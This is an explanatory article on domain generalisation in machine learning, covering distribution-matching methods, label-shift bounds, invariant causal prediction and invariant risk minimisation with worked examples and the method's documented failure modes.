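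Both methods add their penalty to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight like β. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) warns that minimising the CORAL loss alone could produce degenerate features, such as features that are 0 for every input. CORAL is still used for adaptation. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies the covariance-only loss to the features of a network that identifies radioactive isotopes.

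### When class frequencies differ

Suppose that cows make up 50% of the pictures in domain A and 90% in domain B, and that φ(X) has the same distribution in both. A classifier that sees only φ(X) must then predict "cow" equally often in both domains. Let p be the share of pictures it labels "cow". If p is larger than the true share of cows, the surplus must consist of mislabelled camels. If p is smaller, the classifier must have missed some cows. The error is therefore at least |p − 0.5| in A and at least |p − 0.9| in B, so

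err_A + err_B ≥ |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

More data or a larger network can't change this. A classifier with no errors in A has p = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the pictures in B, whereas labelling every picture "cow" would be wrong on only 10% of them. To match the distributions, φ must give at least four in nine cows in B the features of camels. Using the animals' clearly visible shapes would avoid these errors, but exact matching rules that out.

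The argument extends to features whose distributions match only approximately. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of feature values. The rates at which the classifier predicts "cow" can then differ by at most t, so its error rates in the two domains sum to at least 0.4 − t. A classifier that makes no errors in either domain therefore needs features with t ≥ 0.4, which retain enough information about the domain for a domain classifier to be right at least 70% of the time on an equal mix of pictures from A and B.

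Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any class frequencies. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

err_A + err_B ≥ ½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

where each distance is between A and B. The proof goes from the true labels in A to the predicted labels in A, from there to the predicted labels in B, and finally to the true labels in B. The middle distance can't exceed the distance between the features, because the predictions depend only on the features. Each of the other two is at most the square root of the error in its domain. For the cows, with perfectly matched features, this gives a lower bound of only about 0.07, far below the 0.4 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that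 their bound isn't always the tightest possible. It is 0 in the label-reversal example, where the errors actually sum to 1.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) in which the digits have different frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy in the new domain rose within ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy in the training domain kept rising. One would expect this if matching the features too closely does harm. But the digit sets also differ in style, so label shift may not be the only cause. Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced.

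*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that learn invariant features while minimising the training error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. The counting argument supports this strong claim for exact matching. But if the class frequencies differ by only two percentage points, the errors must sum to at least 0.02, which a benefit elsewhere could easily outweigh. Large differences do occur in practice. Galstyan and colleagues point out that TerraIncognita, a benchmark based on the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, has serious label shift between its domains.

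### Matching within each class

C-DANN, a variant of DANN, compares cows only with cows and camels only with camels, using adversarial training to try to make P(φ(X) | Y) the same in every domain. The overall distribution of the features can then change with the mix of animals, so a clearly visible shape is an acceptable feature again. Ground colour is not acceptable, because 80% of cows stand on grass in one training domain and 90% in the other, a difference that ordinary matching missed.

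It also guarantees that the classifier's error rate within each class stays the same in a new domain, provided the matching extends to that domain. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of cows and 15% of camels has an overall error of 10% when the animals are equally common, 6% when 90% are cows and 14% when 90% are camels. Its error cannot exceed 15% for any mix of the two. Galstyan and colleagues prove the special case in which zero training error implies zero test error.

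*DIRL* (2020), a paper on transfer from simulation to the real world, describes two ways ordinary matching fails. Matching can align a class in one domain with a different class in another, or label shift can cause it to mix classes together. Exact class-conditional matching would prevent both, but it requires knowing the class of every example. In domain adaptation the new domain has no labels, so an algorithm has to guess them, and wrong guesses can align cows in one domain with camels in the other. In domain generalisation the training domains have labels, but the method can only match those domains with each other.

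Even perfect class-conditional matching doesn't keep the best prediction the same. In the earlier pneumonia example, coughing is an acceptable feature because it stays equally common within each group, but a classifier that relies on it still misses most of the outbreak unless someone adjusts its predictions to the new prevalence. (Methods that instead aim for a constant relation from features to labels belong to the causal approach.)

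Class-conditional matching can also reject good features. If one domain contains mostly calves and another mostly adult cows, the distribution of shapes among cows differs between the domains, even though shape still separates cows from camels perfectly.

### How invariant trained models are

All of these arguments concern features whose distribution is the same, or nearly the same, in every domain. To study empirically whether training produces such features, Galstyan and colleagues split a model's error on new domains into four parts. The last column of the table gives made-up numbers for a model with a test error of 20%.

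| Part of the error | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | Error on the training domains | 2% |
| Test set inseparability | Extra error of the best classifier fitted to the features of the test domains | 3% |
| Training-test misalignment | Extra test error if one classifier has to fit the training and test domains together | 4% |
| Classifier non-invariance | Extra test error of the classifier that the model actually learned | 11% |

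They also measured how well a linear classifier could identify the domain from the model's final features, first among the training domains and then with unseen domains included. They compared ordinary training with six other methods, including DANN and CORAL, on two datasets without label shift.

One was a version of Colored MNIST in which the digits have different artificial colours in each domain. Every method, including ordinary training, produced features that were invariant across the training domains, possibly because a network that keeps little except the digit's class has nearly invariant features anyway when the classes are equally common. But the unseen domains usually remained easy to identify from their features, and the error on them was mostly above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At a suitable penalty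 strength, its features became invariant across all domains, and its error on new ones fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the features collapse, which raised the training error as well.

The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Invariance across the training hospitals carried over almost completely to the validation hospital, but this didn't make the models accurate. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from inseparability, meaning that even a new linear classifier could not separate tumours from healthy tissue well using their features. The error had no correlation with how difficult it was to identify the hospital from the features.

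Galstyan and colleagues then trained a classifier on the fixed features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The hospitals were easy to tell apart from these features, but with ordinary training the classifier had an error of only 7.0% on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance, since the networks had different architectures and only one was pretrained on ImageNet. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear. Still, the result shows that good accuracy in a new domain does not require domain-invariant features.

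Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *OOD-Probe*, looked for domain information at every layer of the network. They trained models with 22 algorithms at default settings on four image datasets, froze them, and trained linear classifiers called *probes* to predict which training domain an image came from. Most probes did clearly better than chance. The domain was easiest to predict from the early layers on rotated digits, and from the middle layers on two datasets of photographs and drawings.

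These methods usually match only the final features, so domain information in the early layers isn't a failure. In the final layers, which are more informative, the methods differed widely. On rotated digits, CORAL and C-DANN had almost the same accuracy in new domains (98% and 97%), but the probe identified the domain 26% of the time for CORAL and 55% for C-DANN. With five training domains, guessing would give 20%. So C-DANN's features were far from invariant despite its adversarial training, while CORAL's were nearly invariant as far as a linear probe could detect. On a coloured-digit dataset, the probes were only slightly better than chance at all layers, which is roughly consistent with the near-invariance that Galstyan and colleagues found across training domains.

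A probe can identify the domain better than chance even if the model does not use the domain in its predictions. Under label shift, this is sometimes unavoidable. In the example with 50% and 90% cows, a feature that recorded only the correct label would let a probe identify the domain 70% of the time. A probe that does no better than chance is not proof of success either, because the features may have lost the class as well, and a nonlinear probe might still find the domain.

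Zhu and colleagues also found that algorithms whose features revealed more about the domain often had higher accuracy in new domains. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlation across algorithms reached 0.97 at one of the layers. They excluded DANN and C-DANN from that calculation because the accuracies of these two algorithms, 21% and 18% on a task with seven classes, were far from previously published results. On VLCS, which combines photographs from several older datasets, the correlation across algorithms was 0.87 for the final features. But for most algorithms, the correlation was negative across held-out domains. A few failed training runs could have produced the positive correlation on VLCS, since DANN reached only 44% accuracy there, compared with 74% for ordinary training. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that domain information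 helps, but they also don't support the idea that removing more of it reliably improves accuracy.

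## Causal invariance and invariant risk minimisation

The causal approach is to look for an invariant predictor, whose features have the same relation to the label in every domain. The direct causes of the label keep the same relation to it under a wide range of changes.

### Why causes give stable predictions

Suppose that someone wants to predict the level of a river, Y, from recent rainfall, X₁, and the reading of a gauge in the water, X₂. Each number is a deviation from its average. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge. A *structural equation model* has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and some independent noise. Here the equations for the river and the gauge are

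Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂.

An *intervention* replaces one or more equations. A change in climate alters the distribution of X₁, and an engineer who knocks the gauge out of place alters the equation for X₂. Neither affects the equation for Y, so the average river level after a given amount of rain stays the same. In any such model, if nothing intervenes on Y itself, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes does not change.

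Predictions from the gauge are less secure. They fail if somebody knocks the gauge. A change in rainfall also affects them, because the best estimate from a noisy reading lies between the reading and the river's average level, and it should lie closer to the average if the level rarely varies much. Predictions from an incomplete set of causes can fail too. If snowmelt also feeds the river, and rain brings more snowmelt in one region than in another, the relation between rainfall and river level differs between the regions.

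### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this argument in reverse, to find causes by searching for stable relations. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works as follows for linear models:

1. For every subset of the inputs, regress Y on that subset in each domain.
2. Accept the subset unless a statistical test shows that the coefficients or the variance of the errors differ between domains.
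3. Return the inputs that belong to every accepted subset.

For example, suppose N_Y has a variance of 10, N₂ has a variance of 1, and rainfall has a variance of 10 in one region and 20 in another. With enough data, ICP would find the following.

| Inputs | Coefficients in the two regions | Error variance in the two regions | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 and 30 | No |
| Rainfall | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
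| Gauge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.95 and 0.97 | No |
| Rainfall, gauge | (1/11, 10/11) in both | 0.91 and 0.91 | Yes |

Rainfall is the only input in both accepted subsets, so ICP returns rainfall. The regression on both inputs is also stable, because nobody has touched the gauge, and it predicts the river far better than the regression on rainfall alone. ICP still leaves the gauge out because these data do not show that it is a cause.

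If the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, ICP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every input it returns is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, it must contain the inputs common to all accepted subsets. The guarantee does not cover how many causes ICP finds. With only one domain, ICP accepts the empty set and returns nothing.

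ICP can find all the causes only if the domains differ in suitable ways. Peters and colleagues prove that for linear models with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each input that changes its mean or its noise is enough. Often one intervention is enough, if it affects the right cause. But ICP can also miss causes when one offsets another. In one of their counterexamples, Y is the sum of two causes and noise, and one cause tends to cancel the other. Fixing either cause at its average leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so ICP accepts the empty set.

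A test of invariant causal prediction (ICP) on yeast used data on the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP had to predict which genes affect which others without seeing the strain that lacked the suspected cause. Eight of its predictions could be checked against the held-out strains, and six were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. No competing method got more than two of its top eight predictions right. ICP's result depends on the settings, since a looser threshold for how well the model must fit gave 9 correct predictions out of 21. These tests involve interventions absent from training, so they are relevant to distribution shift, but they measure whether an effect exists rather than how accurately a model predicts.

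Domains can also come from splitting one dataset, provided that the variable used for the split is not an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by their distance from the nearest four-year college and looked for causes of obtaining a degree. The 13 attributes gave 8,192 subsets to test, and ICP accepted 1,565. Only two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree, had effects clearly different from zero.

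The number of subsets doubles with every additional input. Peters and colleagues reduce this number by first selecting a few promising inputs, but this does not help with photographs. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and no subset of them corresponds to the shape of the animal in every picture, so a method for images has to construct the causal variables as well as select them.

### A stable rule that other methods miss

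Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this purpose. Their first example has the same equations as the river, but the variances of X₁ and N_Y are now both σ², which is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. N₂ still has a variance of 1. In the domain with variance σ², least squares on both inputs gives the coefficients

1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂.

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two domains |
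|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (rainfall) | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ (gauge) | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on rainfall has the same coefficients in both domains, but its error is more than ten times that of the others. Any method that mainly rewards accuracy on the training domains will therefore use the gauge.

Pooling the domains in equal parts gives the coefficients 1/16 and 15/16, as if σ² were 15. More data from the same two domains would only make these estimates more precise.

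*Worst-case training* minimises the error in the domain where it is highest. In this example, the error of any fixed rule increases with σ², so the worst domain is the one with σ² = 20, and the resulting coefficients are 1/21 and, for the gauge, 20/21. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each domain's error so that a noisy domain does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors, which in this example puts the gauge's coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21.

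*Distribution matching* rejects rainfall because its variance differs between the domains. The only linear combination of X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution in both domains is the one that is always zero. Matching separately for each value of Y would also reject rainfall but keep the gauge, because at a given river level only the gauge reading has the same distribution in both domains.

Requiring equal errors fails as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes *risk extrapolation*, which penalises differences in error between domains. The pooled rule has errors of 0.92 and 0.96, while the rainfall rule has errors of 10 and 20, so the penalty favours the pooled rule. ICP also fails, because it accepts no subset. It rejects the rainfall rule because the error variance changes, and the other subsets because their coefficients change too.

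Whether the rainfall rule is worth its large error depends on how the gauge behaves in new domains. If the gauge gets stuck at zero in a domain with σ² = 10, the pooled rule has an error of 18.8, compared with 10 for the rainfall rule. If the gauge breaks and produces unrelated readings with a variance of 1,000, the pooled rule's error rises to about 898. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all domains in which the average of Y given its causes stays the same and Y's noise stays within a finite range. Across these domains, the rule that uses only the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error, because any reliance on the gauge can cause an arbitrarily large error.

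But if only σ² changes, using the gauge gives lower error for almost all values of σ². The pooled rule's error is (σ² + 225)/256, which is below the causal rule's error of σ² whenever σ² exceeds 0.88. Arjovsky and colleagues write that in this example, robust training works well for noise levels between those seen in training, while IRM works well for all noise levels. The calculation doesn't support that contrast. The causal rule's advantage comes from interventions on the gauge, and neither training domain contains one.

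### The objective and its two levels

IRM replaces the search over subsets of inputs with a search over representations. Let R_e be the risk in domain e. For a representation φ and a classifier w, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R_e(w̄∘φ) for every training domain e.

The constraint contains an inner problem for each domain, which is to find the best classifier for the given features. The outer problem is to find the representation with the lowest total risk among those for which one classifier solves every inner problem. In the example, φ could keep only X₁, and w would then multiply it by 1. If φ keeps both inputs, the best classifier is different in each domain, so φ violates the constraint.

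If φ can only select a subset of the inputs and the loss is squared error, the constraint requires only that the regression coefficients be equal in all domains, as *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) points out. This is weaker than ICP's requirement, which is that the errors also have the same distribution in all domains. IRM can therefore accept rainfall as an input even when its relation to the river has become noisier. But more subsets may pass, so identifying the true causes takes stronger assumptions.

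IRM also does not need a causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It is hard to say which of its variables causes which, but the relation holds under many experimental conditions. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) connects IRM to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of science. The training domains correspond to Nozick's transformations, and the shared classifier is what stays invariant under them.

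### From the constraint to a gradient

If φ is a neural network, each small change to the features would require solving every inner problem again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty. The objective adds λ · D(w, φ, e) to the risk in each domain, where D measures how far w is from being optimal in that domain and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that domain. This distance is easy to compute for linear regression, because a formula gives the best classifier directly.

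This distance is misleading. Suppose that φ outputs X₁ and c·X₂, and that w gives them weights of 1 and 0. The representation is invariant only if c = 0, so training should gradually shrink c. But as c shrinks, the best classifier compensates by giving c·X₂ a larger weight. In the domain with σ² = 10, its weights are 1/11 and 10/(11c). The second weight grows without limit as c approaches 0, then drops to 0 when c = 0.

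| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared gradient of the risk with respect to w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising the distance therefore pushes training away from the solution unless training has already reached it exactly. The last column shows a better measure, the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to w. This gradient is zero when w is optimal, because a small change to w then can't reduce the risk. In this example the squared length is 400c², which decreases smoothly as the gauge disappears, and calculating it doesn't require computing the best classifier.

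The pair (φ, w) is still redundant, because doubling all the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. More generally, an invertible linear change to the features can compensate for replacing one nonzero linear classifier with another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w in advance and learn only φ.

They then show that for linear models, the fixed classifier can be the single number 1. The representation φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier that never changes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) expresses the same equivalence by noting that linear classifiers of any dimension allow exactly the same invariant predictors as multiplication by one number. The final objective is

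minimise Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1} R_e(w·φ)‖² ] over φ.

The penalty checks whether multiplying all the model's outputs by the same number, slightly above or below 1, would lower the loss in a domain. The formula works with any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Training uses small random batches, and squaring a noisy estimate of the gradient would make the penalty too large on average. The implementation therefore multiplies the gradients from two separate batches of the same domain.

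For the pooled rule in the example, the gradient is about +0.59 in the domain with σ² = 10 and −0.59 in the other, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and slightly too small in the second. Pooling adds the two gradients, which cancel, but IRMv1 squares them first, so they cannot cancel. Requiring both gradients to be exactly zero leaves only two linear rules, "predict X₁" and "always predict 0". The second has errors of 20 and 40, so the ordinary risk term favours the first.

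With a finite λ, however, the solution is a compromise between the ordinary loss and the penalty. The penalty is very flat near the rainfall rule, so even with λ = 10,000 the minimum gives the gauge a weight of about 0.12. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a version of this example multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000. The objective is also nonconvex, even for linear models, so the result can depend on where training starts.

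*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the example, with ten dimensions for the causes and ten for the effects. Some versions had hidden common causes, and some mixed all the inputs together so that no single input was a cause. In all eight versions, IRM came closer to the true weights of the causes than ordinary training or ICP did. ICP usually gave little weight to the effects, but it also rejected most of the true causes.

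### Coloured digits

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, is an image version of the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed the data as follows:

1. An image of a digit from 0 to 4 gets the label 0, and an image of a digit from 5 to 9 gets the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped.
3. The colour starts out equal to the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then flips with a probability of 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

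The digit therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. These numbers are almost the same as in the first cow example, with colour in place of the ground. The label noise is essential because without it a network could reach perfect training accuracy from the digit alone, and training would favour colour less.

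They trained small neural networks ten times with each method. For comparison, they also used ordinary training on greyscale images, which makes a network invariant to colour by construction.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
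| Best possible colour-blind model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training relied mainly on colour and did much worse than chance when the correlation reversed. Its training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone gives on average, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. On the reversed test distribution, IRM closed almost nine tenths of the gap between ordinary training and the greyscale model, using only the difference between 80% and 90% colour accuracy in the training environments.

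The test is also designed around IRM's assumptions. The relation between digit and label is the same in every domain, and only the relation between label and colour changes. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve this task equally well, because the digits and the labels are equally frequent in all domains. They also found that IRM's features weren't perfectly invariant, particularly for images on which the model gave extreme outputs. Later comparisons on other datasets were much less favourable to IRM.

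Colour in this experiment is an effect of the label, like the gauge reading. In ordinary photographs, the direction of causation is less clear. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in a dialogue between two fictional students. One cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the handwritten image. The other replies that people label most image datasets by looking at the pictures, so the picture causes the label. If those people apply the same standards everywhere, the distribution of labels given the whole picture is already stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of success.

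By this argument, IRM should help most when the label comes from a source other than the input, such as a biopsy that determines the label of an X-ray. It should help less in the cow example, since anyone can label a cow by looking at the photograph. Ordinary training can still fail there because, according to the dialogue, a network with limited data tends to learn simple features, and a large patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow.

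### How many domains are enough

IRM can only enforce invariance across the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models, this can guarantee invariance across all domains. They assume that

Y = Z₁·γ + ε,

where Z₁ contains the causal variables, γ their fixed weights, and ε noise that is independent of Z₁ and has a mean of zero. The model sees inputs X that are linear mixtures of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, and some linear operation can recover Z₁ from X. The other variables may be correlated with ε, as the gauge is with the noise in the river level. Unlike ICP's identification theorem, this result does not require normal distributions or particular kinds of interventions.

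Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of φ, which is the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training domains in *linear general position*. This means that for every nonzero vector u, the vectors

E_e[XXᵀ]u − E_e[Xε], one for each domain e,

together span more than d − r dimensions. An invariant predictor for the training domains is then invariant in every domain that fits the assumptions.

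The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor is invariant across the training domains but its weights differ from the causal ones by u. Because the classifier is optimal in each domain, φ must map each of the vectors above to zero. A representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero, but these vectors span more than that. So u must be zero, and the predictor is the causal one.

For 100 inputs, the theorem requires 200 domains if φ keeps one feature and 101 if it keeps ten. Few datasets have that many. Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments.

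They also prove that the general position condition holds for almost every possible set of covariance matrices. Real domains may still fail it, because they may differ in only a few respects. In the rainfall example, where only σ² differs, the condition fails however many values of σ² there are. For u = (1, 0), the vector in each domain is (σ², 0), so all the vectors lie on one line. IRM still finds the right rule in this example, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

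*From Approximation to Emergence* states that an invariance objective is natural if the domains change irrelevant correlations and preserve a causal rule, but that a spurious feature can look invariant if the domains do not vary the right factors. For example, if 85% of cows stood on grass in both training domains, no invariance penalty could distinguish the grass from a real cause.

Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations, which include the neural networks they wanted to train. Their approximation also checks only linear classifiers, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives counterexamples where IRM therefore misses the truly invariant predictor. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) adds that IRM's gains over ordinary training are often not reproducible. In a note on the original paper, last updated in April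 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues concede that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but think it is too early to give up.

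## When invariant risk minimisation fails

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models with enough varied domains. Later work found that the method can fail with fewer domains or with non-linear models, and that the approximation IRMv1 causes other failures.

### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model of the data. The label is 1 or −1, with the same frequencies in every domain. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, while the averages of the d_e spurious features differ between domains. All features have normally distributed noise. The learner sees a mixture of the features from which it could in principle recover each one, and it has unlimited data from every training domain.

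If the mixture is linear, whether IRM works depends on the number of training domains. With more than d_e domains, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint uses none of the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With d_e domains or fewer, if the averages of the spurious features are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant rule, so IRM selects it.

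For example, suppose there are two domains and two spurious features, each with a variance of 1. For cows, the features average 2 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so it passes as invariant. One truly invariant feature, also with a variance of 1, averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The last column below gives the errors in a new domain where the first domain's spurious averages have switched signs.

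| Classifier uses | Error in the training domains | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 2% | 98% |
| Both | 1% | 93% |

A third training domain in which both spurious features average 2 for cows would expose the sum, because it would average 4 there.

This requirement is milder than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the number of inputs. If 10,000 pixels are a linear mixture of 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, 101 domains are enough, whereas the earlier theorem requires more than 10,990. But 101 is also the minimum, and few datasets have that many domains. Colored MNIST has two domains and one spurious feature, colour, so by this count it is about the easiest case possible.

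The threshold matters only if future domains can differ in all d_e directions. If all the domains' averages lie on one line, for example, anything that stays constant across two distinct training domains will also stay constant in new ones.

### Recognising the training domains

A non-linear representation can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training:

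1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
2. For inputs inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. For inputs outside them, output all features.
4. Put the classifier from ordinary training on top.

Inside the balls, this predictor is identical to the ideal invariant one. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, the balls can be chosen to leave out at most about four training examples in a million, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. If the mean of every spurious feature in a new domain is 3.5 standard deviations from its mean for either class in either training domain, the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training on more than 98% of the new examples. If the spurious correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time.

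The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRMv1's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also notes that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. In Colored MNIST, both training domains contain red and green versions of every digit, so no representation can recognise a test picture as unfamiliar.

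Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM has no advantage over ordinary training here. It can fail in domains far from the training data, and if the training domains covered all possible domains, ordinary training would do just as well. But there seem to be cases between these two. In Colored MNIST, the training and test pictures overlap, but the strength of the colour correlation in the test domain is far outside the training range. IRM beats ordinary training there by a wide margin.

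### A false invariant made of two bits

IRMv1 can also fail with unlimited data and complete overlap. The smallest example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces each Colored MNIST image to two bits, the digit X₁ and the colour X₂. These and the label Y are each 1 or −1. The digit differs from the label in 10% of examples in every domain. The colour differs from the label in 20% of examples in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

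Consider predictors f that output a when both bits are 1, and b when the digit is 1 but the colour is −1. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a domain if E[f²] = E[fY]. If β is the rate at which the colour disagrees with the label, this means

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds in two domains, it holds for every β. Comparing the coefficients of β gives a = b or a + b = 1.25. Substituting each of these into the rest of the equation leaves four solutions.

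| a | b | What the predictor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always outputs 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Uses only the digit |
| 0.956 | 0.294 | Also uses the colour |
| 0.294 | 0.956 | Also uses the colour, in reverse |

Full IRM accepts only the first two predictors. It rejects the third because its output of 0.294 for a picture with digit 1 and colour −1 is too low in both training domains, where the best outputs are 0.38 and 0.50. When the bits agree, its output of 0.956 is slightly too high. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all outputs by the same number would help, and no single number corrects both errors, so the penalty is zero.

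The next table gives the losses, defined as half the squared error. IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight λ chooses the third solution because it has the lowest training loss of the four.

| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (digit only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
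| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and raising λ increases this reliance. Adding training domains doesn't help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each one.

This failure affects only the predictors' confidence, though. The first three predictors in the table make the same yes-or-no decisions, which are right 90% of the time in every domain. In the paper's repeat of the example with neural networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training, but its test loss was about the same.

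Full IRM can also choose badly. In another example from the paper, two features are both truly invariant, and IRM must use one or the other. Predictions from the first have a loss of 0.47 in every domain. Predictions from the second have a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between domains from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM picks the second feature, although its worst-case loss is higher. This can happen because IRM requires the best prediction given the features to stay the same across domains, but doesn't require the features to stay equally informative.

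### Collapse to a constant output

Correlations measured in finite training sets are slightly off, so usually no informative predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* illustrates this with three two-bit domains in which enforcing the exact constraint selects the digit rule. After shifts of at most half a percentage point in the rates of disagreement, only "always output 0" satisfies the constraint. The penalty weight therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to allow the small violations that sampling noise causes.

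*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, in which training failed when the penalty was too small or too large. When it was too small, the network behaved as in ordinary training, with a test accuracy of around 10%. The most common failure came from too large a penalty, which made the network give the same output for every picture and kept its accuracy at 50%. Training could not recover from this because the features carried no information for a classifier to use.

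The same failure probably explains some results in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022). One version of IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on three classification tasks. This is about ln 2, the loss from always giving two classes equal probability. Another way of optimising IRMv1 lowered the test loss to 0.51 and 0.47 on two of the tasks, so the collapse was at least partly an optimisation problem.

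The most important trick in the reproduction was to start with no penalty and increase its weight gradually, so that the network learned useful features before the penalty erased them. The network eventually reached a test accuracy above 60%, close to the published result, although training remained unstable. But the code stopped training when accuracy was acceptable on all domains, *including the test domain*, because its author found no principled way to choose when to stop from the training domains alone. Keeping a separate domain for this choice would raise the minimum number of domains to four.

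### When the published results reproduce

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) systematically varied the Colored MNIST experiment. They used a penalty weight of 1 for the first 100 training steps and 10,000 for the remaining 400.

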